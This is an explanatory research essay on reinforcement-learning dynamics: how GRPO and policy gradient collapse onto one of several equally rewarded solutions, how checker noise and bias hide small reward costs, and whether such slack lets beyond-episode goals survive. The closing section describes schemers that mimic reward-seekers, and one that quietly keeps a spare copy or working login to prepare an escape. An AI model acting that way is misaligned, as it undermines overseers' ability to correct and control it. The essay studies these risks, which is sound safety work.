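GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to output either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. In every ordinary run except one, the model ended up giving only one answer. Most runs settled on 1, which the model already favoured before training.

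The runs that settled on 1 could be close to the optimum if the model started with an overwhelming preference for 1. The runs that settled on 2 can't be, because at the optimum the initially more common answer stays more common. Something in the training process changed the ratio between the two answers, even though neither the reward nor the penalty favored the change.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, got a different result in a much smaller setting with 100 possible actions, half of them rewarded, in two separate blocks. GRPO kept both blocks for every positive β. They note that developers don't always use an explicit penalty, but still find the formula for π* a reasonable guide because models start at the reference policy and seldom train to convergence, which keeps them close to it. That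 argument seems too weak when solutions earn equal reward, because a policy can stay fairly close to its starting point overall while the ratio between two particular solutions changes a lot.

### Without the penalty, the commoner solution grows faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the plain policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters in whatever direction raises average reward fastest. In their simplified setting, the parameters are *logits*, one score zᵢ for each solution, and a solution's probability pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Training then changes each logit at the rate

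dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ·aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the solution's reward minus the current average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the model learns about a solution only when it produces it.

Call deleting A and archiving B, and let f be the failure rate. The average reward is 1 − f, so both successes have an advantage of f. Subtracting one logit's rate from the other's gives

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = f·(p_A − p_B).

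Deletion is more common than the other solution, so its lead grows even though both earn the same reward. But the rate of growth is proportional to f, so the growth slows as the model fails less often.

Two quantities stay constant during this process, and together they determine archiving's share of successes at any success rate. The first is exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A), because the rates for A and B imply that exp(−z_A)·dz_A = exp(−z_B)·dz_B. The second is the sum of the logits, because the three rates add up to zero. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its starting probability, the first quantity is 1/0.2 − 1/0.3 = 1.67, and the second fixes the product of the three exponentials at 0.03.

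The result depends on how many ways there are to fail. The table's middle columns compare a single kind of failure with failures spread over very many wrong solutions.

| Success rate | Archiving's share, one way to fail | Archiving's share, very many ways to fail | Archiving's share under natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 31% | 12% | 40% |
| 99% | 17% | 1.2% | 40% |
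| 99.9% | 7% | 0.12% | 40% |

When there is only one way to fail, archiving at first rises from 20% of all attempts to 28% by the time the model succeeds 90% of the time. It declines only later, when deletion replaces archiving among the successes faster than the overall success rate grows.

When there are many ways to fail, each wrong solution is so rare that training barely changes its logit. The success rate can then rise only if the logits of the correct solutions rise, and the logit for deletion rises faster. This column is probably the more realistic one for language models, because they can get a long task wrong in many ways.

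### Is collapse inevitable and exponential?

Sinha and colleagues claim that this process inevitably collapses onto one solution, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. They also claim that the ratio between two solutions diverges exponentially, and say all of this applies to equally rewarded solutions too.

The exponential part doesn't hold for ties, because it requires the gap between the two update rates to stay above some fixed level, and the gap contains the factor f, which goes to zero. In the example with one way to fail, archiving's share eventually falls only as the square root of the failure rate, so cutting the share to a tenth requires cutting failures to a hundredth. Each further cut in failures takes longer. Compared with reaching 90% success, reaching 99% takes about 8 times as long and reaching 99.9% takes about 66 times as long.

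*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO. The losing solutions shrink as a power law in training steps, and exponentially only when time is measured on an artificial clock that slows down as failures disappear. With M equally common ways to fail, the losing solutions' share falls in proportion to the failure rate raised to the power M/(M + 1). The share is therefore proportional to the square root of the failure rate when M is 1, and nearly proportional to the failure rate itself when M is large, which matches the two middle columns of the table.

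Inevitability also depends on the update rule. *Natural policy gradient* measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities, whereas plain policy gradient measures it by how far the parameters move. In the simplified setting, the natural version removes the factor pᵢ, so each logit changes at the rate aᵢ. Because deletion and archiving have the same advantage, their logits rise at the same rate, and archiving stays at 40% of successes.

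Even then, chance can move the ratio. Each update uses a small sample of attempts, and if archiving comes up more often than usual among the successes, it gets more reinforcement. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. If drift continued until only one solution was left, that solution would be archiving 40% of the time, because drift doesn't change archiving's average share. This could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less common answer.

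The claim doesn't hold in general, but it is fairly accurate for long training without a penalty on tasks with many ways to fail, since a solution that accounts for only 1.2% of successes has nearly disappeared.

### Group-normalised rewards

GRPO replaces aᵢ with the group-relative advantage described earlier. If k of G attempts pass, and we ignore the tiny constant in the advantage's denominator, each pass has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(G − k)). With seven passes out of eight, each pass has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65.

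When all eight attempts in a group pass, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the ratio between deletion and archiving. This happens in 43% of groups when the success rate is 90%, and in 92% when it is 99%. The variant DAPO uses only groups with mixed results.

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed of training. It scales every logit's rate by the same number at any given moment, so archiving's share at each success rate stays as in the table. But the standard deviation shrinks as failures become rare, so dividing by it partly offsets the weakening gradient. With one way to fail, GRPO takes about 3.5 times as long to reach 99% success as to reach 90%, and about 10 times as long to reach 99.9%. It therefore reaches the high success rates, where the table's shares are most lopsided, much sooner than the plain policy gradient does.

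Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of correct solutions. Let yᵢ be a solution's share of the successes. With an error-free check, they find

dyᵢ/dt = η·√(f(1 − f))·yᵢ·(yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²),

where η is the learning rate. A solution gains share if yᵢ is above the sum of the squared shares, and loses share if it is below.

Suppose four solutions have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The sum of the squared shares is 0.30, so the threshold for growth is 30%. The first solution grows, the last two shrink and the second is briefly unchanged. As the first grows, the threshold rises above 30% and the second starts to shrink too. The order of the solutions never changes, so the one that was most common at the start eventually reaches 100%. Solutions exactly tied for first place would keep equal shares, but any small difference between them would grow until only one remained.

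The result describes average behaviour in a model whose solutions fall into separate groups. Rad and colleagues ran experiments on programming tasks to test how errors in the check affect learning, but they didn't track which correct solution training settled on.

### A head start can outweigh a cost

The same pull can protect a solution that earns slightly less. Suppose archiving starts out as 90% of successes but earns 0.99, where deletion earns 1. Under the plain policy gradient, with c for the cost,

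d/dt log(p_B/p_A) = f·(p_B − p_A) − c·p_B·(2p_A + f).

The first term is archiving's advantage from being more common, and the second is the effect of its lower reward. They balance at a failure rate of about 0.23%, so archiving keeps gaining on deletion until the model succeeds more than 99.7% of the time. By then archiving's share has grown, which lowers the balance point. If archiving has reached 99% of successes, the failure rate has to fall to about 0.02% before deletion starts to regain share.

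With endless training, the penalty would eventually outweigh the failures, because it stays the same while they disappear. Recovery would be slow, though, because its speed is proportional to how often the model still deletes.

Small differences in reward matter more under GRPO with small groups. When every attempt in a group passes and the group contains both solutions, a deduction for one solution is the only difference in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it, as it did with the penalty per command. A common solution that earns slightly less reward on average is more likely to persist if it loses that reward through occasional failures than through a small deduction on every attempt.

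### Evidence from trained models

Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for varied behaviour. This suggests that a solution can get a head start if there are many ways to carry it out, because the agent is more likely to stumble on it. In the disk task, that probably favours deletion, because archiving requires several commands in the right order.

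They also trained a language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on problems with several valid answers. After GRPO with a penalty for drift, repeated sampling recovered 16% of the valid answers on causal inference problems, 32% on three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% on logical expressions. After a modified version of GRPO, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. The model can therefore give far more of the valid answers than it does after unmodified GRPO, but without the untrained model's results we can't tell how many GRPO removed.

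Narrowing can continue after performance stops improving. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its chance of solving a problem from two harder test sets in one attempt hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of the training budget that went to problems the model solved at least seven times in eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

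This measures narrowing only indirectly, because it counts solved problems rather than equally rewarded solutions to the same problem. But it does show that training keeps changing which answers a model can produce when almost no reward is left to gain.

Huang and colleagues looked more directly at solution methods, which they call strategies. They prove that under certain conditions, including a very small learning rate, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one strategy for each problem. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose at first but often fell abruptly late in training. This happened with five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for drift.

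The researchers tracked the concentration during training with an index of how similar the updates from different attempts are. The index is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and rises as they become alike. It crossed the researchers' warning threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. The index is a proxy and doesn't count strategies, but distinct strategies had become harder to elicit when the researchers prompted models for particular methods.

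The drop in accuracy is more than the theory of ties predicts. In the disk example, concentrating on deletion never lowers the success rate. Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to do well across many problems, so losing tied solutions on one problem can reduce reward on others. Consistent with this, they treat GPQA, a science test with four possible answers per question, as an exception and didn't expect a collapse there.

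Their explanation for why the penalty failed doesn't apply to ties either. They prove that a penalty can't prevent concentration when the reward gap between the best strategy and the second best is large enough relative to β. An exact tie has no gap, so the optimum keeps the old ratio. So either the strategies differed in how reliably they worked, or training missed the optimum, as it did in the experiment with 1 and 2.

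A plausible reason training would miss it is that the penalty's push to restore a rare solution is roughly proportional to how often the model produces that solution. A solution that makes up one in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so the penalty seldom acts to restore it.

### Training that favours rare solutions, or common ones

To keep answers varied, GX-Chen and colleagues give good answers extra reward, with more for those that were rarer under the reference policy. At β = 0.01, an answer 100 times rarer than the most common good one gets an extra 0.046, just enough to make the two equally common at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often.

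The modified GRPO that Sinha and colleagues tested divides each reward by how often that solution appears in the group. In theory, each solution's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. This would protect option-preserving solutions even when they earn less reward than the alternatives. If archiving earned 0.9 and deletion 1, archiving would still make up 47% of successes, whereas a drift penalty with β = 0.01 would practically eliminate it. Developers who adopt such methods to increase variety would also greatly increase training slack.

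An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed changing the update so that each action gets only a finite amount of reinforcement.

Self-distillation has the opposite effect. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a version in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen one of the model's correct answers. The copy is shown common solutions more often and favours attempts that resemble what it was shown, so common solutions get more support than equally correct rare ones. With the 100 actions, this method settled on whichever rewarded block the model had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the penalty for drift. Even the ideal policy under self-distillation can be more lopsided than the starting one, which is not the case under GRPO.

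They also trained a model to find paths through graphs that had several kinds of route to the target, some with 11 nodes and others with 15. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs but used the fewest kinds of route. When the researchers removed links so that fewer routes worked, it solved none of the graphs. The routes it had lost were valid during training, but it didn't need them until the links were removed.

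### Which habits survive

Training can therefore remove a habit of keeping options open, or make it permanent, even if the habit has no effect on reward. If a model already archives in most of its successful attempts when reinforcement learning begins, ordinary training will probably make it archive in nearly all of them, whereas a model that archives in a small minority of them will probably come to do so even less often.

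Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose a model starts to prefer archiving halfway through training, when deletion already accounts for 99% of successes. If the preference is weak and changes only an occasional choice, archiving stays rare and will tend to become rarer. If the preference is strong enough to make the model archive most of the time, archiving immediately becomes the common solution, and the pull towards the common solution now favours it.

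The simplified models treat each task separately, but a preference for open options would affect many tasks, and an update on one task changes behaviour on others. Huang and colleagues found that reinforcing one solution usually makes others that use the same method more likely. If the same holds across tasks, a model that archives on most tasks could come to archive more on a task where it rarely did so at first. Its behaviour on a tied task would then depend largely on habits from pre-training, which are shaped in part by how often the people whose text it learned from made a copy before deleting anything.

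## How small a cost can training detect, and how much does noise hide?

When archiving earns slightly less reward than deletion, training puts some pressure on the model to archive less often. But the model learns about the difference only from the attempts it makes, and chance can easily hide a small difference.

### Counting attempts

Suppose the disk task is hard enough that deletion passes 50% of the time and archiving 49%. The preservation cost c is then 0.01, but every attempt earns either 0 or 1, so a comparison between two attempts is almost entirely luck. If the model makes n attempts with each solution, and a single reward has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the cost to be at least two standard errors,

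c ≥ 2σ√(2/n), so n ≥ 8σ²/c².

At pass rates near 50%, the standard deviation of the reward, σ, is 0.5. Detecting a difference in reward of 0.01 between two solutions then takes 20,000 attempts with each, and detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 2 million with each.

Published research runs are small by this standard. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, sampled 128,000 answers in each run, and Rad and colleagues sampled about 164,000. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sampled about 613,000, the largest count here. If all 613,000 answers had involved a choice between archiving and deletion, split evenly, the smallest detectable cost would have been about 0.0026. Leading developers presumably sample far more, but sampling 100 times as many answers makes the smallest detectable cost only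 10 times smaller.

The real threshold is probably higher, for two reasons. If only one task in 100 offers the choice, the smallest detectable cost in the same run rises tenfold, to 0.026. And if the model archives in only 1% of its attempts, detecting a cost of 0.01 takes about a million attempts, because the comparison needs about 10,000 in which the model archives.

These figures also assume that what the model learns about archiving on one task carries over to others. In Rad and colleagues' run, the model attempted each task only 16 times. With eight attempts for each solution, the smallest cost in reward that training can detect from a single task is 0.5.

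The two-standard-error threshold is a convention, and smaller differences in reward still affect training. With 200 attempts for each solution and a reward difference of 0.01, deletion has the higher average reward about 58% of the time. Training therefore favors deletion on average from the start, but for a long time this effect is smaller than the random variation.

### When the checker makes mistakes

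A checker can reject a correct answer (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). If it makes these errors at random, a solution that truly succeeds with probability p passes the check with probability

false-positive rate + J·p, where J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The false-positive rate is the same for both solutions and cancels when we compare them, so a true difference of c shrinks to J·c.

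When both error rates are 10%, J is 0.8. In the example with pass rates near 50%, the visible difference falls from 0.01 to 0.008, and the number of attempts needed rises from 20,000 to about 31,000.

The increase is much larger on a task that the model has mostly solved. If deletion passes 99% of the time and archiving 98%, rewards hardly vary, and about 1,200 attempts with each solution are enough when the checker is perfect. With 10% errors of both kinds, the observed pass rates are 89.2% and 88.4%. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.8 and rewards vary far more, so the number of attempts needed with each solution rises to about 12,400.

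Nearly all of this increase comes from false negatives. With 10% false negatives and no false positives, the comparison takes about 9,900 attempts. With 10% false positives and no false negatives, it takes about 1,300, because the model almost never gives a wrong answer that the checker could accept.

For a model that usually fails, false positives do more damage than false negatives, for the same reason. Rad and colleagues' results fit this. They took a model that solved 12.8% of its programming problems and trained it separately with two checkers, each with a J of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when all the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives.

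### How often real checkers err

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from many studies. For four of these rates, the last column of this table shows how many attempts are needed with each solution to tell a 99% pass rate from a 98% one. These figures come from applying the calculation above as though the errors were random.

| Checker | False negatives | False positives | J | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
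| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 10,300 |
| Language model as checker, same mathematics test | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 44,700 |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 55,600 |
| Weak AI judge, medical rubric criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 | 8,600 |

An average error rate can mislead, though, because checkers make more errors on some tasks than on others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. With a false-negative rate of 0.6% and no false positives, the comparison takes about 1,700 attempts. So small losses of reward may be fairly easy to detect on the tasks a model has mastered.

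Test suites err in both directions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some are too strict and others too vague or misleading. Tests can be too lenient as well. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found a wrong patch able to pass the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. (This is the share of tasks with a hole in them, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.)

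Human judgements also contain errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary English with database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions.

### Speed and destination

As long as J is above zero, the better solution still earns more on average, so longer training can make up for the noise. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". In their theory of GRPO without a penalty for drift, the failure rate falls towards zero when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and rises when J is negative. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

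They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B by flipping verdicts at random on 10,239 Python tasks:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning moves in the direction the theory predicts, but where it ends up is still untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs well behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the runs would have ended.

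Random noise can keep training from removing a slightly worse solution, but only for a time. A habit of archiving that lowers reward by 0.01 might survive a run of 100,000 attempts and disappear in a run of 10 million. Noise therefore increases training slack for a fixed budget, and developers can reduce that slack by paying for more training.

The extra training can be very long. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the failure rate late in training is inversely proportional to the square of training time if the checker makes no false negatives, but only to training time itself if it makes some. With false negatives, cutting the failure rate to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as long, rather than 10 times.

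With a penalty for drift, noise also changes the policy that training ends at. The best policy reduces the ratio of archiving to deletion by a factor of exp(−c/β). Random checker errors replace c with J·c, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. In the earlier example, with c and β both at 0.01, archiving ended at 20% of successes. It ends at 23% if J is 0.8 and at 29% if J is 0.5, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues find that the failure rate depends on noise in a similar way.

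Noise also changes the balance between solutions that earn exactly the same reward. Updates would normally stop once a task is fully solved, but if 10% of correct answers are wrongly rejected, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one such error. These groups still produce updates, which reinforce whichever solution happened to be rejected less often. The ratio between the tied solutions therefore keeps drifting, and a solution that preserves options could disappear or become dominant by chance long after the model has learned the task.

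### Experiments that seem to disagree

Three papers from 2026 look as though they contradict one another about how much noise this kind of training can tolerate.

The most optimistic result is from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for some groups of attempts. Trained with a perfect checker, the model scored 89.0% on held-out problems. Inverting the results for up to 20% of groups lowered this score by less than one point, and inverting them for 30% lowered it by two, but scores fell substantially from 40% onwards.

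Inverting a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group without scrambling the order of the attempts, so with 20% of groups inverted, the average push is simply 60% of the clean one. Errors in individual attempts did more damage. When Plesner and colleagues inverted all the test results for a random 10% of attempts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for a perfect checker. When they inverted 10% of individual test results, it was 85.4%. (Each figure comes from only two noisy runs.)

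Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, so that training rewarded the model for repeating its own mistakes. Its average score over five tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct in the dataset used by earlier work, which had suggested that even fully wrong answers do little harm. On the database queries, five models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

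*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used the model's own most common wrong answers, but in several subjects and with two families of models. In most settings, scores stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70%, but Llama models, and Qwen on puzzles about graphs, did worse once the share reached 50%. Llama earned almost the same training reward whatever the share of wrong answers, which suggests that it was memorising them.

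Gupta and Joshi reconcile the first two papers by pointing out that random flips and wrong answer keys are different kinds of noise. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the second and third papers differ, since both used nearly the same kind. The choice of problems may explain part of the difference, because Rahman and colleagues kept only those that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Wording may also explain part of it, since a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could count as "close to clean" in one paper and as damage in another.

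It also matters whether the model can produce the wrong answer at all. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that if it can't, every attempt fails and the group produces no update. Such answers don't reward anything, but the loss of usable data can still be serious. In a run with only 800 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 on six mathematics tests when 10% of the problems had these unreachable answers, and 36.1 when 50% did.

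These experiments measured overall accuracy, not whether training still selects against a solution that earns 1% less reward. That selection barely changes overall accuracy. If archiving makes up 20% of attempts and passes one percentage point less often than deletion, eliminating it raises the overall pass rate by 0.2 points. Plesner and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. So training could have eliminated a habit like archiving in the clean runs but not in the noisy ones, and the reported scores would look the same.

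### Bias breaks ties

Random errors affect both solutions equally. If the checker is harder on one of them, it creates a difference in reward that has nothing to do with how well they work. Suppose it wrongly rejects correct archiving attempts more often than correct deletions, by a margin d. If archiving truly succeeds with probability p, then

visible cost = J·c + d·p.

For example, the script in the disk task might mistakenly add up the free space on both drives, so that some archives on the second drive push the total below the limit. If this happens in 2% of successful archiving attempts, with J = 0.8, c = 0.01 and p = 0.98, the visible cost is about 0.028 instead of 0.008. A bias of the same size against deletion would give archiving about 0.012 more reward than deletion. Training responds only to the checker's reward, so the bias becomes part of the preservation cost, and more training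 strengthens its effect.

Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with sums of decimal numbers. One of their checkers rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed equations. The models first learned to avoid the marker and then caught up with models trained on a perfect checker. Another checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both got better at the sums, though more slowly than usual. In each case the checker accepted only some of the equally correct answers, and the models learned to give those.

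Biases in ordinary checkers can be much bigger than the reward losses considered here. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the correct one. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker can be very noisy without favoring any language, but that a checker that rejects correct answers more often in one language pushes training away from that language.

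A check that passes flawed work can also hide a real cost. If archiving sometimes corrupts a file and the script measures only free space, the corruption doesn't lower the reward.

Errors that recur on particular tasks are harder to classify. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so further attempts at that task don't average the error out. Such errors can still average out over many tasks if they are unrelated to the choice between solutions, and then the number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts at each.

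Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow either. In the largest category of wrongly accepted programs that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, so there was probably no single habit for training to reinforce. Archiving might well be a habit that training could reinforce, since a model can do it in much the same way on many tasks.

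A bias can only act on behaviour that the model produces. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers gave an AI judge eight biases. The models in training discovered six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### How group normalisation magnifies small differences

So far, the lost reward has come from occasional failures. A small deduction on every attempt, such as a penalty for extra commands, can be much easier to detect. If all attempts pass, and archiving always earns 0.999 while deletion always earns 1, comparing one attempt of each kind is enough to show which earns more.

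GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every attempt passes, it magnifies this 0.001 difference, as it did the earlier charge per command. In a group of four deletions and four archiving attempts that all pass, the standard deviation is only 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If half of each kind fail, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the advantages of a successful deletion and a successful archiving attempt differ by only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

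If all eight attempts pass and only one archives, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed the task while the other seven succeeded. With two attempts per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

The constant that prevents division by zero limits this magnification. If the constant is 0.0001, the advantages in the all-pass group are about ±0.83 instead of ±1. A deduction of 0.00001 would produce advantages of only about ±0.05, so very small deductions escape detection.

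Checker errors reduce the magnification only in the groups where they occur. A single false negative in a group of eight raises the standard deviation to about 0.33 and shrinks the effect of the deduction to 0.003. But with 10% false negatives, 43% of groups on a solved task still contain no error, and the deduction has its full effect in those groups. Noise therefore cuts the average push against archiving by a little more than half. If archiving instead causes occasional failures, training has no such advantage in detecting them, because false negatives look just like those failures.

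Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes little when rewards are only 0 or 1. For groups of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by at most a factor of about 1.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a fractional reward, the share of 40 people who named a recommended item. If one list of recommendations contains an item that a single person named, and the other lists contain no named items, the first list can get the same advantage as if all 40 people had named its item. One training run with this reward became unstable, but another, with an added control on length, worked normally, so such extreme magnification is a worst case.

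Reward models give finer scores, but the division magnifies the noise in those scores along with the real differences. If the scores of equally good answers vary by about 0.2, detecting a reward difference of 0.001 between two solutions still takes around 320,000 attempts with each, because dividing the noise and the difference by the same number doesn't make the difference easier to detect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a reward model.

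Developers can therefore change how strongly training responds to small deductions without changing the reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three algorithms by how they handle the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so the deduction of 0.001 gives advantages of ±0.0005 in the all-pass group, 2,000 times smaller than under GRPO. DAPO uses only groups with mixed results, so the effect depends on how it defines "mixed". If it compares full rewards, it keeps the all-pass group and magnifies the deduction. If it compares only whether each attempt passed, it discards the group, and the deduction for archiving has no effect there.

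## Does reward slack shelter beyond-episode goals from selection?

A habit of archiving files can survive training if it doesn't reduce reward, or reduces it so little that noise hides the loss. The last step of the argument goes from the habit to a goal behind it, such as completing a project of the model's own for which it will need those files next month. Slack protects such a goal only from being selected against for lowering reward. Training may still gradually weaken the goal in other ways, and something other than slack has to create it.

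### Motivations that cause their own selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, gives a method for working out which motivations training strengthens. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, meaning any computation inside a model that affects what the model does. A pattern has a lot of influence if it changes the probabilities of actions substantially and in many situations. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns that led to highly rewarded actions. A *motivation* is a pattern that steers the model towards actions it believes will bring about some outcome. (The term is only a tool for predicting behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for each motive.)

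To judge how strongly training favours a motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris work out what the motivation would make the model do, then how much those actions would help the motivation keep its influence in *deployment*, when developers put the model to use. Their example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a reward model's score. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests does fairly well, but it could earn more reward by also passing the faulty tests and pleasing the reward model.

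Three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed.
- *Schemers* want something that deployment would help them get, such as paperclips in the distant future, and earn reward as a means to it.
- *Optimal kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that together earn the most reward, such as wanting tests to pass in coding and wanting users to be pleased in conversation.

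All three would free the 50 gigabytes in the disk task. Since reward doesn't separate them, other factors must determine which one a model develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors *implicit priors*. They include habits from pre-training, the simplicity of a motivation, the speed of the reasoning it needs, and how salient developers have made the motives they intended. A vast range of long-term goals would each make a model scheme, and the number of such goals matters too.

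Mallen and Shlegeris compare all this to Bayesian updating. In those terms, for two motivations,

odds after training = odds before training × relative effect of selection.

If a beyond-episode goal and another motivation earn the same reward on every training task, selection on reward doesn't change their relative odds. Slack therefore allows beyond-episode goals without making them more likely, so if they were unlikely before training, equal reward leaves them unlikely.

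The same formula limits one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, training could offset that ratio with 100 updates that each halve the remaining possibilities, and a training run may contain millions of updates. But an update can halve the possibilities only if the goals lead to behaviour that earns different rewards.

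A competent schemer doesn't need slack to protect its goal, because it deliberately earns the reward. Slack matters more for a model that has a beyond-episode goal but doesn't yet understand that training could change it. Carlsmith notes that a schemer gives up reward when it sabotages work or deliberately underperforms, so a cautious one would behave exactly like a reward-seeker until it had a clear chance to escape. Slack could let it prepare in the meantime by keeping a spare copy or a working login, as long as neither lowered its score.

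*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) comes closest to estimating how likely this kind of shelter is. It compares models that want reward in the current episode with models that want it for every copy of themselves. The post tentatively gives 55% to the first type, 25% to models of the second type that deliberately protect their goal from training, and 20% to models of the second type that don't. A model in the last group could survive if training episodes are isolated from one another, because its wider goal would then rarely reduce its reward. These are guesses about near-future models, conditional on their being one of the three types, but 20% is not negligible.

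### The effort of thinking ahead

A model with a beyond-episode goal has to do extra reasoning, and training may penalise that reasoning even if the resulting action loses no reward. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform about 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input. If it takes ten steps to work out that earning reward serves some later goal, those steps use 0.1% of the computation available for the task. He thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any benefit from the simplicity of schemers' goals, if training is sensitive enough to respond to either.

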